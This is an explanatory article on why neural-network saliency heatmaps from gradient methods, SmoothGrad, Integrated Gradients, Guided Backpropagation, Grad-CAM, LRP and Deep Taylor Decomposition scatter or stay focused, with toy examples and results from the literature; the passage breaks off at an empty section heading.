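# Why some neural-network heatmaps scatter and others stay focused: Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, LRP and Deep Taylor Decomposition

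## What a heatmap shows and what can go wrong with it

A heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map, scores each pixel or region of an input image by its contribution to a neural network's output. Heatmaps commonly show high positive scores in red and, if the method allows negative scores, pixels that count against the output in blue. They serve mainly to check what the output depends on. A classifier can reach high accuracy by exploiting artifacts in its data, as Montavon, Samek and Müller warned in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), and a heatmap may expose this. Medical researchers use explanation methods widely. In *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) gathered about 409 brain-imaging studies from 2017 to 2025 that applied them to deep networks.

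Different methods can produce very different heatmaps for the same network and image. Methods built on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the pixels, often produce speckled or misplaced maps. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation are well-known refinements of this approach. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) and Deep Taylor Decomposition (DTD) pass shares of the output back through the network, and their maps are often compact. A compact map is easier to read, but whether it also describes the network more accurately depends on what the scores measure and how each method works back from the output to the pixels.

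### The network and its two passes

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives from the layer below by a set of weights, sums the results and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the total. In the networks discussed here, this function is nearly always the ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

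Image classifiers are usually convolutional. Each neuron in a convolutional layer receives values from a small patch, often three by three positions, and the layer uses the same weights at every position in the image. This shared set of weights is called a filter, and the grid of outputs it produces is called a feature map, so a layer with N filters outputs N feature maps. Early filters respond to small local patterns, and later ones combine these into patterns that cover more of the image. The feature maps usually get smaller in later layers. In VGG-16, a standard classifier that many of the studies use, the feature maps of the last convolutional layer are only 14 by 14, so each cell corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

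The final layers turn these feature maps into one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Heatmap methods mostly explain the logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, chose it because a class's probability can also rise when the other classes' scores fall.

The forward pass computes the logits from the pixels. The backward pass works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule to find how much the output would change if an earlier value changed slightly. At a weighted sum, it multiplies the derivative by the forward pass's weights. At a ReLU, it keeps the derivative if the neuron was active and sets it to zero otherwise. Training uses this procedure to adjust the weights, while a heatmap method leaves the trained weights unchanged and continues the pass towards the pixels.

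### Sensitivity and contribution

Suppose a toy network computes f = 1·x₁ + 3·x₂ and receives the input x = (10, 1), so its output is 13. The gradient is (1, 3), which means that a small change in x₂ moves the output three times as much as an equal change in x₁. But x₁ contributes 10 of the 13 units and x₂ only 3. The two inputs therefore rank in opposite order depending on whether we measure sensitivity or contribution, and both rankings are correct.

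A heatmap can show how sensitive the output is to each input or how much each input contributed to the output. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference with two investments. An investor puts $100,000 into one that returns 1.05 times the stake and $1,000 into another that returns 10 times the stake. The next dollar should go into the second, but $105,000 of the final $115,000 came from the first. For images, Montavon and colleagues contrast the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" with "what makes this image a car?".

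The difference can affect where a map's scores fall. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, trained a network to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Maps of the squared gradient were uneven, and a good deal of their score fell on the border of the image, where there was no ink. DTD maps covered the whole digit but were somewhat blurred. The network had a single hidden layer and the inventors of DTD ran the test, so it is more useful as an illustration of the difference than as evidence that DTD is the better method. If a map is meant to show sensitivity, a high score on an empty border may not even be a mistake, since adding ink there might well have changed the output.

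In the two-input example, the contributions are easy to compute because the function is linear. The natural extension to a deep network is Gradient × Input, which multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value. In a ReLU network without biases, these products still add up to the logit. But adding up to the logit is a weak requirement. The DTD paper gives two absurd maps that satisfy it, one that spreads the output evenly over all pixels and one that assigns all of it to the first pixel.

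Whichever method produces it, a heatmap also cannot show how pixels work together, because it gives each pixel only one number. Suppose the output is the smaller of two pixel values and both pixels equal 1. Setting either pixel to zero lowers the output by 1, and so does setting both to zero. Scores of 1 and 1 match the single removals but overstate the joint one, while scores of ½ and ½ match the joint removal but understate the single ones. Ancona and colleagues proved that, for five methods including Gradient × Input and a basic form of LRP, the scores match the effect of removing every possible set of inputs only if the model behaves linearly.

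### What each method changes in the backward pass

Simonyan and colleagues compute the gradient map with one unmodified backward pass from the logit to the image, then take absolute values and keep the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel. A high score means that a small change to that pixel would change the logit a lot. Gradient × Input uses the same backward pass and differs only in multiplying the gradient by the input at the end.

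Ordinary backpropagation through a ReLU blocks the derivative wherever the neuron's output was zero in the forward pass. Guided Backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) describe in *Striving for Simplicity*, also blocks it wherever the derivative from the layer above is negative. They wanted clear pictures of the patterns that activate neurons in the higher layers, and they call the result "an imputed version" of the gradient rather than a true one.

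*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) carries the derivatives back from the logit only as far as the last convolutional layer. It averages the derivatives over each feature map to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps, sets negative totals to zero, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues chose that layer because its neurons respond to whole object parts and still preserve the parts' positions, which later layers lose. The resulting map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells on VGG-16 before enlargement.

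LRP uses relevance in place of the derivative. It treats the logit as the total relevance and works backward through the network, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs according to a propagation rule. The rule should conserve relevance, so that the total stays the same from layer to layer. Montavon and colleagues compare this to electric current, where what flows into a node of a circuit must flow out again. Many propagation rules are possible, so LRP is a family of methods.

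Deep Taylor Decomposition (DTD) derives some of LRP's rules mathematically. It expands each neuron's relevance to first order around a nearby point where that relevance is zero, then uses the terms of the expansion to divide the relevance among the neuron's inputs. For layers that follow a ReLU, this gives the z+ rule, which divides relevance among positive contributions only and is the same as LRP with α=1, β=0.

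| Method | Quantity carried backward | Smallest unit scored | Negative scores | Scores add up to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Derivative | Pixel | Usually hidden by the absolute value | No |
| Gradient × Input | Derivative | Pixel | Yes | Only without biases |
| Guided Backpropagation | Derivative, without its negative part at each ReLU | Pixel | Possible | No |
| Grad-CAM | Derivative | Cell of a late feature map | No | No |
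| LRP | Relevance | Pixel | Depends on the rule | Yes, if the rule conserves relevance |
| DTD | Relevance | Pixel | No | Yes, under its assumptions |

Guided Backpropagation and LRP both fit on either side of a simpler division often used in this literature, between gradient methods and modified propagation rules. Guided Backpropagation starts from the gradient but is also a modified rule, and Rahman and colleagues accordingly group it with LRP and DTD, leaving Grad-CAM among the gradient methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) likewise lists it as a first derivative with a modified rule. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) analyses LRP as a modified method but counts its most basic rule as gradient-based, because in ordinary ReLU networks that rule gives the same map as Gradient × Input.

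To explain scatter, it is more useful to group methods by whether they discard negative terms. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, put Guided Backpropagation, the z+ rule and DTD in one family because all three discard negative terms during the backward pass. Methods also differ in whether they estimate contributions. Gradient × Input and basic LRP estimate contributions and keep the negative terms, while Guided Backpropagation discards negative terms without dividing the output into contributions. A plain gradient map and a DTD map differ in both respects, so comparing them cannot show which difference made the DTD map compact.

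### Three kinds of scatter

Complaints about "noisy" or "scattered" heatmaps cover at least three different faults.

- **Pixel speckle.** Neighbouring pixels receive very different scores, often with opposite signs, and the map looks like dust. Ancona and colleagues saw it in every gradient-based map they made of Inception V3, a large image classifier, and connected it with the methods' poor accuracy in predicting whether a pixel counts for or against the class.
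- **Blobs in the wrong place.** The map is smooth and may be quite compact, but it lies over a part of the image that the object does not occupy. Coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's are the usual setting, since one cell covers hundreds of pixels and the enlargement blurs its outline.
- **Edges drawn everywhere.** The map traces thin outlines of all the objects in view, including those of other classes. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph of a cat and a dog for which the Guided Backpropagation maps of the two classes are nearly identical. Such a map looks crisp. It is scattered in the sense that its scores fall on objects with no bearing on the class in question.

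A blob in the wrong place is the hardest of these faults to judge, because it is hard to tell from the map alone whether the model or the method is at fault. Ancona and colleagues identify this as the basic difficulty in evaluating heatmaps. Suppose a network for chest X-rays has come to rely on a hospital's marker in the corner of the film. A correct heatmap would highlight the corner, and a radiologist would call it misplaced. A poor method could produce the same heatmap for a sound network.

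### Focused, class-sensitive, faithful, plausible

A map is focused if most of its total score lies in a few connected regions. Focus describes only how the map looks. A map is class-sensitive if it changes with the class being explained. It is faithful if it reflects what the network's output depends on, and plausible if it looks right to a human expert, whether or not it is faithful.

The terms "plausibility" and "faithfulness" come from research on language. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. The paper gives the example of a text generator trained on human-written explanations, which can produce convincing reasons with no guaranteed link to the decision. Similarly, an edge detector can produce pictures that resemble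 heatmaps, even though it uses neither the network nor its training data. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when much depends on the decision, such as when a judge relies on a prediction of reoffending.

Focused maps are more persuasive, which is a reason for caution. Ancona and colleagues argue that people favour maps that match their expectations over maps that may reflect the network's behaviour more closely. In their example, a handwritten zero, one method produced a tidy map with high scores in the empty middle of the digit. Another method, which blanked out one pixel at a time, produced a more scattered map. When they deleted pixels in order of score, the scattered map's order changed the output faster at first, and the tidy map's order did so only after about 20 pixels. Neither map was better throughout, and a viewer could not have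 told from their tidiness where each was stronger.

Nobody can directly observe what a large network's output depends on, so researchers test heatmaps indirectly. The model-randomization test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and measures how much the map changes. The occlusion test hides the highest-scored pixels or regions first and measures how much the output changes. The expert-overlap test compares the map with regions marked by specialists, often using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

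Only the randomization and occlusion tests bear on faithfulness. A close match with human markings is a common measure of plausibility, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes, but it cannot replace a test of faithfulness. A faithful map of the network that relies on the hospital's marker, for example, would match human markings poorly. Tests of faithfulness can also disagree with each other. They rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models. For image heatmaps, Zheng and colleagues describe the methods that filter out negative terms as strong on occlusion tests but largely insensitive to randomized weights.

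## Why plain gradients look like noise

The speckle in a gradient map comes from the way the derivative builds up through a deep network. It is not a calculation error, because each score in the map is an exact derivative. Researchers disagree about how much of the speckle helps explain the network's decision.

### Many paths with opposite signs

For a network with two hidden ReLU layers, the gradient with respect to the image is

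g = W₁ᵀ M₁ W₂ᵀ M₂ v

W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the hidden layers, and v holds the weights that lead to the logit. M₁ and M₂ are diagonal mask matrices with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. Each additional hidden layer adds one weight matrix and one mask.

Multiplying this out turns each pixel's derivative into a sum over all the paths from that pixel to the logit, which is how Ancona and colleagues write it. A path contributes the product of its weights if every neuron on it is active, and zero otherwise. With two fully connected layers of 1,000 neurons, each pixel has a million paths. The weights can be positive or negative, so the products can be too, and most of them cancel. If 10,000 paths each contributed +1 or −1 at random, the total would typically be about 100 in size, with either sign. A neighbouring pixel's paths have different weights, so its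 total may have the opposite sign.

Neighbouring pixels can have very different gradients even though a convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere. Suppose six grey pixels in a row have the values 0.51, 0.50, 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.52. A filter with weights (1, −1) slides along the row and feeds five ReLU neurons, whose sum is the output f. Only three of the five differences are positive, so f = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₃ − x₄) + (x₄ − x₅), and the gradient is (1, −1, 1, 0, −1, 0). The row looks uniform, but its gradient map is speckled. If all five neurons were active, the four inner pixels would have a gradient of zero, so the speckle inside the row comes from the irregular pattern of active and inactive neurons. A small change in the input can alter this pattern. For example, raising the second pixel from 0.50 to 0.515 switches off the first neuron and changes the gradient to (0, 0, 1,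 0, −1, 0).

Gradient × Input has the same speckle. In the original row it gives (0.51, −0.50, 0.52, 0, −0.50, 0), which adds up to the output, 0.03. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so multiplying the gradient by them barely changes the pattern of signs. In ReLU networks the basic LRP rule gives the same map, so it has the same speckle. Multiplication can still make a map look sharper, but *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that some of this sharpness may come from edges in the image. Multiplication also gives a score of zero to any pixel whose value is zero, so if zero stands for black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

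### Shattered gradients

In the six-pixel example, a tiny change to the input changed the gradient abruptly. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues showed in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) that this gets worse as networks get deeper. They wanted to explain why very deep networks are hard to train, and they analysed networks at initialization, when the weights are still random.

Their simplest networks took one number as input and gave one as output, with 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2 and measured how strongly the values at nearby inputs were correlated. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted like Brownian motion, so nearby inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

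Balduzzi and colleagues also proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers. With ten layers, it is about 0.001. The proof counts the paths that are active for both inputs. A typical input activates half the neurons in a layer, and two typical inputs activate a quarter of the neurons in common. Half of the neurons active for one input are therefore active for the other, so a path active for one input is also active for the other with probability 1/2ᴸ. Different paths are uncorrelated when the weights are random, so only the shared paths contribute to the correlation.

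Residual networks, or resnets, have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A skip connection has no ReLU, so it stays open for every input. At each layer, the skip connection and the ReLU branch contribute equally to the gradient's variance. Two inputs share all of the skip connection's contribution and half of the ReLU branch's, so the correlation falls more slowly, as (3/4)ᴸ. Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard size, slows the fall further, to roughly 1/(β√L), where β is a factor that scales the ReLU branch. For a 100-layer resnet, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1. In a plain network of that depth, the correlation is indistinguishable from zero. In convolutional networks given small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, gradients also became noise-like much faster without skip connections.

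The white noise in this result appears when the input changes, whereas speckle is variation between the pixels of one map. Shattering therefore implies that maps of similar images can differ erratically, but the cancelling paths are still needed to explain why a single map is uneven. The rates also depend on random, independent weights, which a trained network no longer has. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training, but their theorems do not quantify how much remains.

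Other experiments show that gradients are still unstable after training. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gave a trained VGG-16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself. In a trained Inception v3, Smilkov and colleagues found that the derivative for a single pixel swung widely as they changed the image too slightly for a person to notice. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) added noise of 0.5 to 2.5% of the input range to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Accuracy fell only mildly, but the maps became much less similar to the originals. None of these experiments measures how the instability grows with depth, so they do not confirm the 1/2ᴸ rate for trained networks.

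Dombrowski and colleagues attribute the instability to the curvature of the network's output, including the sharp bend in each ReLU. They made the maps more stable by training with smaller weights, a smooth replacement for the ReLU, or a penalty on second derivatives. How noisy a map looks therefore depends on the trained model as well as the heatmap method. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) makes the same point.

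### Irrelevant features that pass through the network

Speckle might also reflect real features of the model. Smilkov and colleagues allowed that pixels scattered across an image may be central to the decision, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats the question as unsettled. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Koo and colleagues, 2019) argues that much of the speckle marks irrelevant features. A ReLU passes on any positive value, whether or not it helps to identify the class, so background features can stay active through every layer and give background pixels a nonzero gradient.

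To test this, Kim and colleagues covered the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 by 10 patch of random pixel values and trained a network on the result. The patch was useless for telling the classes apart, and test accuracy barely changed, but the gradient maps still had nonzero scores inside the patch. They conclude that gradient maps can be untruthful. However, the scores correctly measure sensitivity, since training does little to make a network insensitive to pixels that carry no information about the class.

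In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified images and switched off either object or background activations inside the network, a few at a time. Removing object activations reduced the correct class's lead over the next-highest class much more than removing background activations did. In the feature maps, however, the network seemed to keep both kinds of feature about equally often. The argument depends on this observation, but they judged it by eye and left measurement to future work. They also traced gradients back through Inception v4, where small background gradients in the late layers grew as the backward pass multiplied them by more weights.

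Rectified Gradient (RectGrad) reduces this noise by filtering the backward pass at every ReLU. It multiplies each neuron's activation by the derivative that reaches it, and passes the derivative on only if the product exceeds a threshold. Suppose a layer's output is a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ and the activations are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The products are then 3, 20, −100 and 0. RectGrad keeps the derivative for a₂, which makes the largest positive contribution, even though a₁ has the largest activation and a₄ has the largest derivative. In most of the original tests, the threshold kept only the top 2% of products in each layer.

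The resulting maps had little score in the background, even compared with other methods' maps that Kim and colleagues had cut to a similar sparsity. Since RectGrad discards most of the signal by design, clean maps alone are weak evidence that it finds the right pixels. A better test is to replace the highest-ranked pixels throughout the dataset, retrain the network, and see how far accuracy falls. Averaged over different amounts of removal, accuracy was 0.539 with RectGrad's ranking, 0.557 with the gradient map's and 0.556 with a random ranking. RectGrad had a larger advantage when Kim and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked pixels instead, and the gradient map again did no better than a random ranking. These tests support the claim that raw gradients rank pixels poorly by their usefulness for the class. Because each test trains a new network, it does not directly show what the original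 one relied on.

### Patterns from pooling and strides

Some speckle is too regular to come from randomly cancelling paths. Many networks shrink their feature maps by strided convolution, in which the filter moves two or more positions at a time. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a 16 by 16 image of ones and a 2 by 2 filter that has three weights of 1 and one of −1. With a stride of two, each pixel meets only one of the four weights. The gradient of the summed output is therefore −1 at one pixel in every 2 by 2 block and 1 at the other three, which forms a repeating grid even though the image is uniform.

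Max-pooling, another way to shrink feature maps, keeps only the largest value in each block. The backward pass sends the whole derivative to that value's position and zero to the rest, whereas average pooling would spread it evenly. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by splitting gradients into spatial frequencies, with high frequencies representing rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. In a ResNet50, the high-frequency content jumped at each max-pooling layer. An untrained copy showed a similar profile, which suggests that the cause is the architecture rather than anything the network learned. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced the high frequencies, though some remained. VGG-16 behaved similarly, and reducing its max-pooling stride to one also lowered the high-frequency content.

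Muzellec and colleagues consider this high-frequency content uninformative. After they filtered it out, the gradient predicted the effect of small input changes almost as well as before. Filtering also improved the maps on a score that combines an occlusion test with its reverse, which adds the highest-scored pixels to a blank image. The score rose from 0.18 to 0.28 for the gradient map and from 0.20 to 0.26 for Gradient × Input. They had chosen the filter's cutoff to maximise this score, although on different images. A second measure, which compares the pixel scores with the effect of removing random sets of pixels, hardly changed. They found that this measure gives higher values to high-frequency maps even when the maps are random, so the lack of improvement may not count against filtering.

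Herdt and colleagues' results suggest that the grid may not be entirely spurious. They replaced the strided convolutions in trained networks with smoother layers that imitated them, which lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, by at most 0.17 percentage points. Maps from hidden layers became smoother. They did slightly better than the original maps when the highest-scored pixels were added to a blurred image, but 11.8% worse when those pixels were deleted. Herdt and colleagues suggest that strided convolution makes the original network depend more on some pixels than on others. If so, the grid comes from the architecture and still accurately describes the network.

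### What SmoothGrad averages

SmoothGrad is meant to remove the unstable part of the gradient. It makes about 50 copies of the image, adds independent random noise to every pixel of each copy, computes a gradient map for each copy, and averages the maps. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the pixel range usually worked best. If a pixel's derivative changes sign from copy to copy, the values largely cancel. This requires the maps to keep their signs until after the averaging. Averaging 50 independent values shrinks random variation by a factor of about seven.

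In the six-pixel row, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is much larger than the differences between pixels, so each neuron is active in roughly half the copies. With enough copies, the gradients of the four inner pixels average to within 0.1 of zero. The two end pixels would still average about 0.5 and −0.5 even with more copies, because each belongs to only one difference.

SmoothGrad therefore leaves any pattern that persists across the noisy copies, including the grid from strided convolution, because noise in the pixels does not change where the filter is applied. This fits Muzellec and colleagues' finding that filtering out high frequencies raised SmoothGrad's score from 0.23 to 0.37, the largest gain of any method they tested. Steady responses to irrelevant background features should also remain after averaging. In Kim and colleagues' retraining tests, SmoothGrad's ranking was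 barely better than a random one.

Smilkov and colleagues offered their explanation as a conjecture. Seo, Choe and colleagues disputed it in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018). They showed that for a smooth network, SmoothGrad approximately equals the ordinary gradient plus a series of higher derivatives, and concluded that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. But expanding Gaussian smoothing in derivatives gives this same series, so their formula is compatible with the original explanation. The formula also fits ReLU networks poorly, because their higher derivatives are zero everywhere except at the bends, where the gradient jumps. Sarpong and Commey describe SmoothGrad more simply as the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. More noise makes the map steadier but moves the smoothed model further from the original. *Gaussian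 Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) also analyses this trade-off.

### What Integrated Gradients averages

Integrated Gradients addresses saturation, where a feature has already had its full effect and small changes to it no longer affect the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero even though increasing x from 0 raised the output. Saturation mainly explains why important pixels are missing from a gradient map. It can also make speckle more prominent, because background scores stand out more when the object's scores are small.

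The method follows a straight line from a baseline, often a black image, to the actual image. It averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line, then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between its value and the baseline's. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is ½, and multiplying by the difference of 2 gives the correct total of 1. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline.

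This averaging doesn't always remove speckle. In a ReLU network without biases, brightening an image from black multiplies every neuron's value by the same factor and leaves the masks unchanged. The gradient is therefore the same at every point on the path, so Integrated Gradients gives the same map as Gradient × Input, including for the six-pixel row.

Real networks have biases, but much of the noise still accumulates. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, split the path at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its rise. For Inception v3, this happened after 28% of the path on average. The scores from the rest of the path added up to only a tenth of the total, because positive and negative values cancelled between pixels, but their overall magnitude was about 2.5 times that of the scores from the first part. They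 also looked noisier and did worse on an occlusion test. On all three networks tested, the first part alone gave better results than the whole path.

In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) explain that the noise does not average out because irrelevant pixels can have large gradients along the path, and these tend to point in similar directions from one step to the next, so they add up. To avoid regions with large irrelevant gradients, their method changes only some pixels at each step, starting with those with the smallest derivatives. Samek and colleagues keep the straight line but average over several randomly chosen paths, which combines Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad.

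## How Guided Backpropagation sharpens the picture and loses the class

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients compute ordinary gradients and then average them. Guided Backpropagation instead changes the backward pass, discarding negative values at every ReLU. This replaces the speckle with crisp outlines, but the outlines are almost the same for every class.

### Three rules for the backward pass

Each ReLU neuron has a total z from the forward pass, and the backward pass brings it a value R from the layer above. The ordinary gradient passes R on if z is positive. The deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, ignores z and passes R on if R is positive. Guided Backpropagation passes R on only if both are positive. For a single neuron, the rules give these results:

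| z | R | Gradient map | Deconvnet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When z = 2 and R = −3, the neuron is active and counts against the class, since raising its output would lower the logit. Only the gradient keeps the −3. When z = −1 and R = 4, the neuron is inactive for this image, but the deconvnet still passes the 4 back.

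Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used the deconvnet to show which pattern in an image had activated a neuron. At each layer, the deconvnet undoes the pooling, applies a ReLU, and applies the layer's filters in reverse. To undo max-pooling, it needs "switches", which record the position of the largest value in each block. Zeiler and Fergus added the ReLU because feature maps are never negative in the forward pass, so their reconstructions should not be either. Simonyan and colleagues showed that, for the standard layer types, this ReLU rule is the only real difference between the deconvnet and ordinary backpropagation.

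Springenberg and colleagues needed a method for a network that had no max-pooling and therefore no switches. The deconvnet gave no recognizable pictures of the higher layers, so they added the gradient's condition on z. The record of active neurons then took the place of the switches. Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Salient deconvolutional networks* compared these three ReLU rules and a version with no ReLU rule, each with and without switches. Image edges appeared only under the two rules that discard negative values. Guided Backpropagation's rule gave a crisp picture even without switches.

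### Why the average filter looks like the image

Suppose an image patch has only two pixels, so we can draw the patch and the filters as arrows in a plane. The filters all have length 1 and are spread evenly over all directions. A filter responds if it points within 90° of the patch. For each responding filter on one side of the patch, there is another at the same angle on the other side, so their sideways parts cancel in the average. The average of the responding filters therefore points in the same direction as the patch, even though few of them resemble it individually. Its length is the average of cos θ between −90° and 90°, where θ is the angle between a filter and the patch. This equals 2/π, or about 0.64.

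Suppose random weights, positive and negative, connect these filters to the logits. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the responding filters with positive weights. These are a random half of the responding filters, so their average still points along the patch. For another class, it keeps a different half with nearly the same average. The gradient also includes the filters with negative weights, so the filters cancel and leave only a random remainder. The deconvnet drops the negative weights but includes filters that did not respond, so its filters point in every direction and also cancel.

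Eight filters spaced 45° apart are enough to show the effect. The four that respond can lie at 22.5° and 67.5° on either side of the patch. Class A gives a weight of 1 to the filters at 22.5° and −67.5°, and −1 to those at −22.5° and 67.5°. Class B has the opposite weights. With the patch at (1, 0), the gradient is (0, −1.08) for A and (0, 1.08) for B, both at right angles to the patch. Guided Backpropagation gives (1.31, −0.54) for A and (1.31, 0.54) for B, each only 22.5° from the patch. Both logits are zero because the positive and negative contributions cancel, yet the patch shows up clearly for both classes.

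Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved a general version of this. Their network has an input layer, one convolutional layer with N filters and a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. All weights are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c. For the gradient and Guided Backpropagation, the map for class k is proportional to

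Σⱼ Pⱼ Σᵢ h(vᵢⱼₖ) wᵢ 1[wᵢ · yⱼ > 0]

Here yⱼ is the j-th patch of the image, wᵢ is the i-th filter, and vᵢⱼₖ is the weight that connects that filter's output at patch j to the logit. The bracket equals 1 if the filter responds and 0 otherwise, and Pⱼ puts the result back at the patch's position in the image. The function h leaves v unchanged for the gradient and sets negative values to zero for Guided Backpropagation.

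With many filters, the inner sum approaches N times an average. Under Guided Backpropagation, the positive part of v averages c/√(2π), and the filter term averages c/√(2π) times the patch scaled to length 1. Neither average depends on k, so every class gets the same map. When the patches are put back together, the formula gives a copy of the input image in which faint patches are too strong relative to the others, because every patch was scaled to length 1. If all the original patches had the same length, the result would be approximately the input image.

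For the gradient, v averages zero, and the map approaches Gaussian noise as N grows. The deconvnet's map also does, because the filters average zero. Zheng and colleagues later relaxed the Gaussian assumption and extended the recovery result to other rules that discard negative terms.

### Small filters, pooling and depth

The recovery needs far more filters when each filter has more weights. If a random filter of length 1 with 27 weights (three by three pixels in three colours) responds, its component along the patch is only about 0.15 on average. For a neuron connected to all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image, the figure is about 0.002. The sideways part is then much larger than the part along the image, and averaging it away takes an enormous number of neurons. Nie and colleagues estimate that the number of filters must grow in proportion to the number of weights in each. For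 27 weights, around 1,000 filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1.

They tested this with a photograph of a tabby cat. In a convolutional network with random weights and 256 filters of seven by seven pixels, Guided Backpropagation produced a recognizable cat, while the gradient and the deconvnet produced noise. In a fully connected network with random weights and 4,096 hidden neurons, all three methods produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden neurons and a smaller image, the fully connected network gave a worse picture than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

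Max-pooling makes the deconvnet behave much like Guided Backpropagation. The largest value in a block is usually positive, so the switches mostly lead back to neurons that were active. When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to their random network, the deconvnet's output changed from noise to a recognizable cat. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) had already argued that the deconvnet gets its information about the particular image from pooling, and that without pooling it shows only average features. The match with Guided Backpropagation is imperfect because the switches skip active neurons that aren't the largest in their block, and some blocks have no active neurons. Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the odd textures in deconvnet maps.

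Adding layers to a random network changes little. The values passed back to the first convolutional layer are still roughly independent and centred on zero, so the same averaging applies. Guided Backpropagation reproduced the cat in fine detail even on an untrained VGG-16 with random weights.

### What training changes

The theorem assumes random weights, so it does not directly cover trained networks. Nie and colleagues argue that after training, Guided Backpropagation recovers only part of the image, and that this part still does not depend on the class. Trained filters no longer point in every direction, so some patches activate none of them and disappear from the map. Many first-layer filters detect edges, so flat patches drop out there. Later convolutional layers remove more patterns.

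To explain why the class still has little effect, they looked at VGG-16's first fully connected layer. The weights of two randomly chosen neurons there had nearly identical histograms. They inferred that the modified gradients of any two neurons in this layer are almost the same, so any positive combination of them gives the same map. Similar histograms are weak evidence for this, because two neurons can have the same set of weights in a different order and respond to different features.

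Nie and colleagues tested this more directly by loading VGG-16's trained weights up to a certain layer and leaving the later layers random. As they added trained convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared from the map. Once the trained weights reached the last convolutional block, training the fully connected layers as well hardly changed the map. Those layers turn visual features into class scores, so a map that barely depends on them can show little about the choice of class. Sixt and colleagues ran a test that Adebayo and colleagues had devised, and likewise found that the map stayed the same when they randomized only the last layer.

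In the reverse experiment, one layer was random and all the others were trained. A random first layer blurred the map, a random layer in the third block gave a clean map that kept much of the background, and a random layer in the fifth block gave a clean map with no background. The early layers therefore influenced the map's appearance the most.

### How much the maps change with the class

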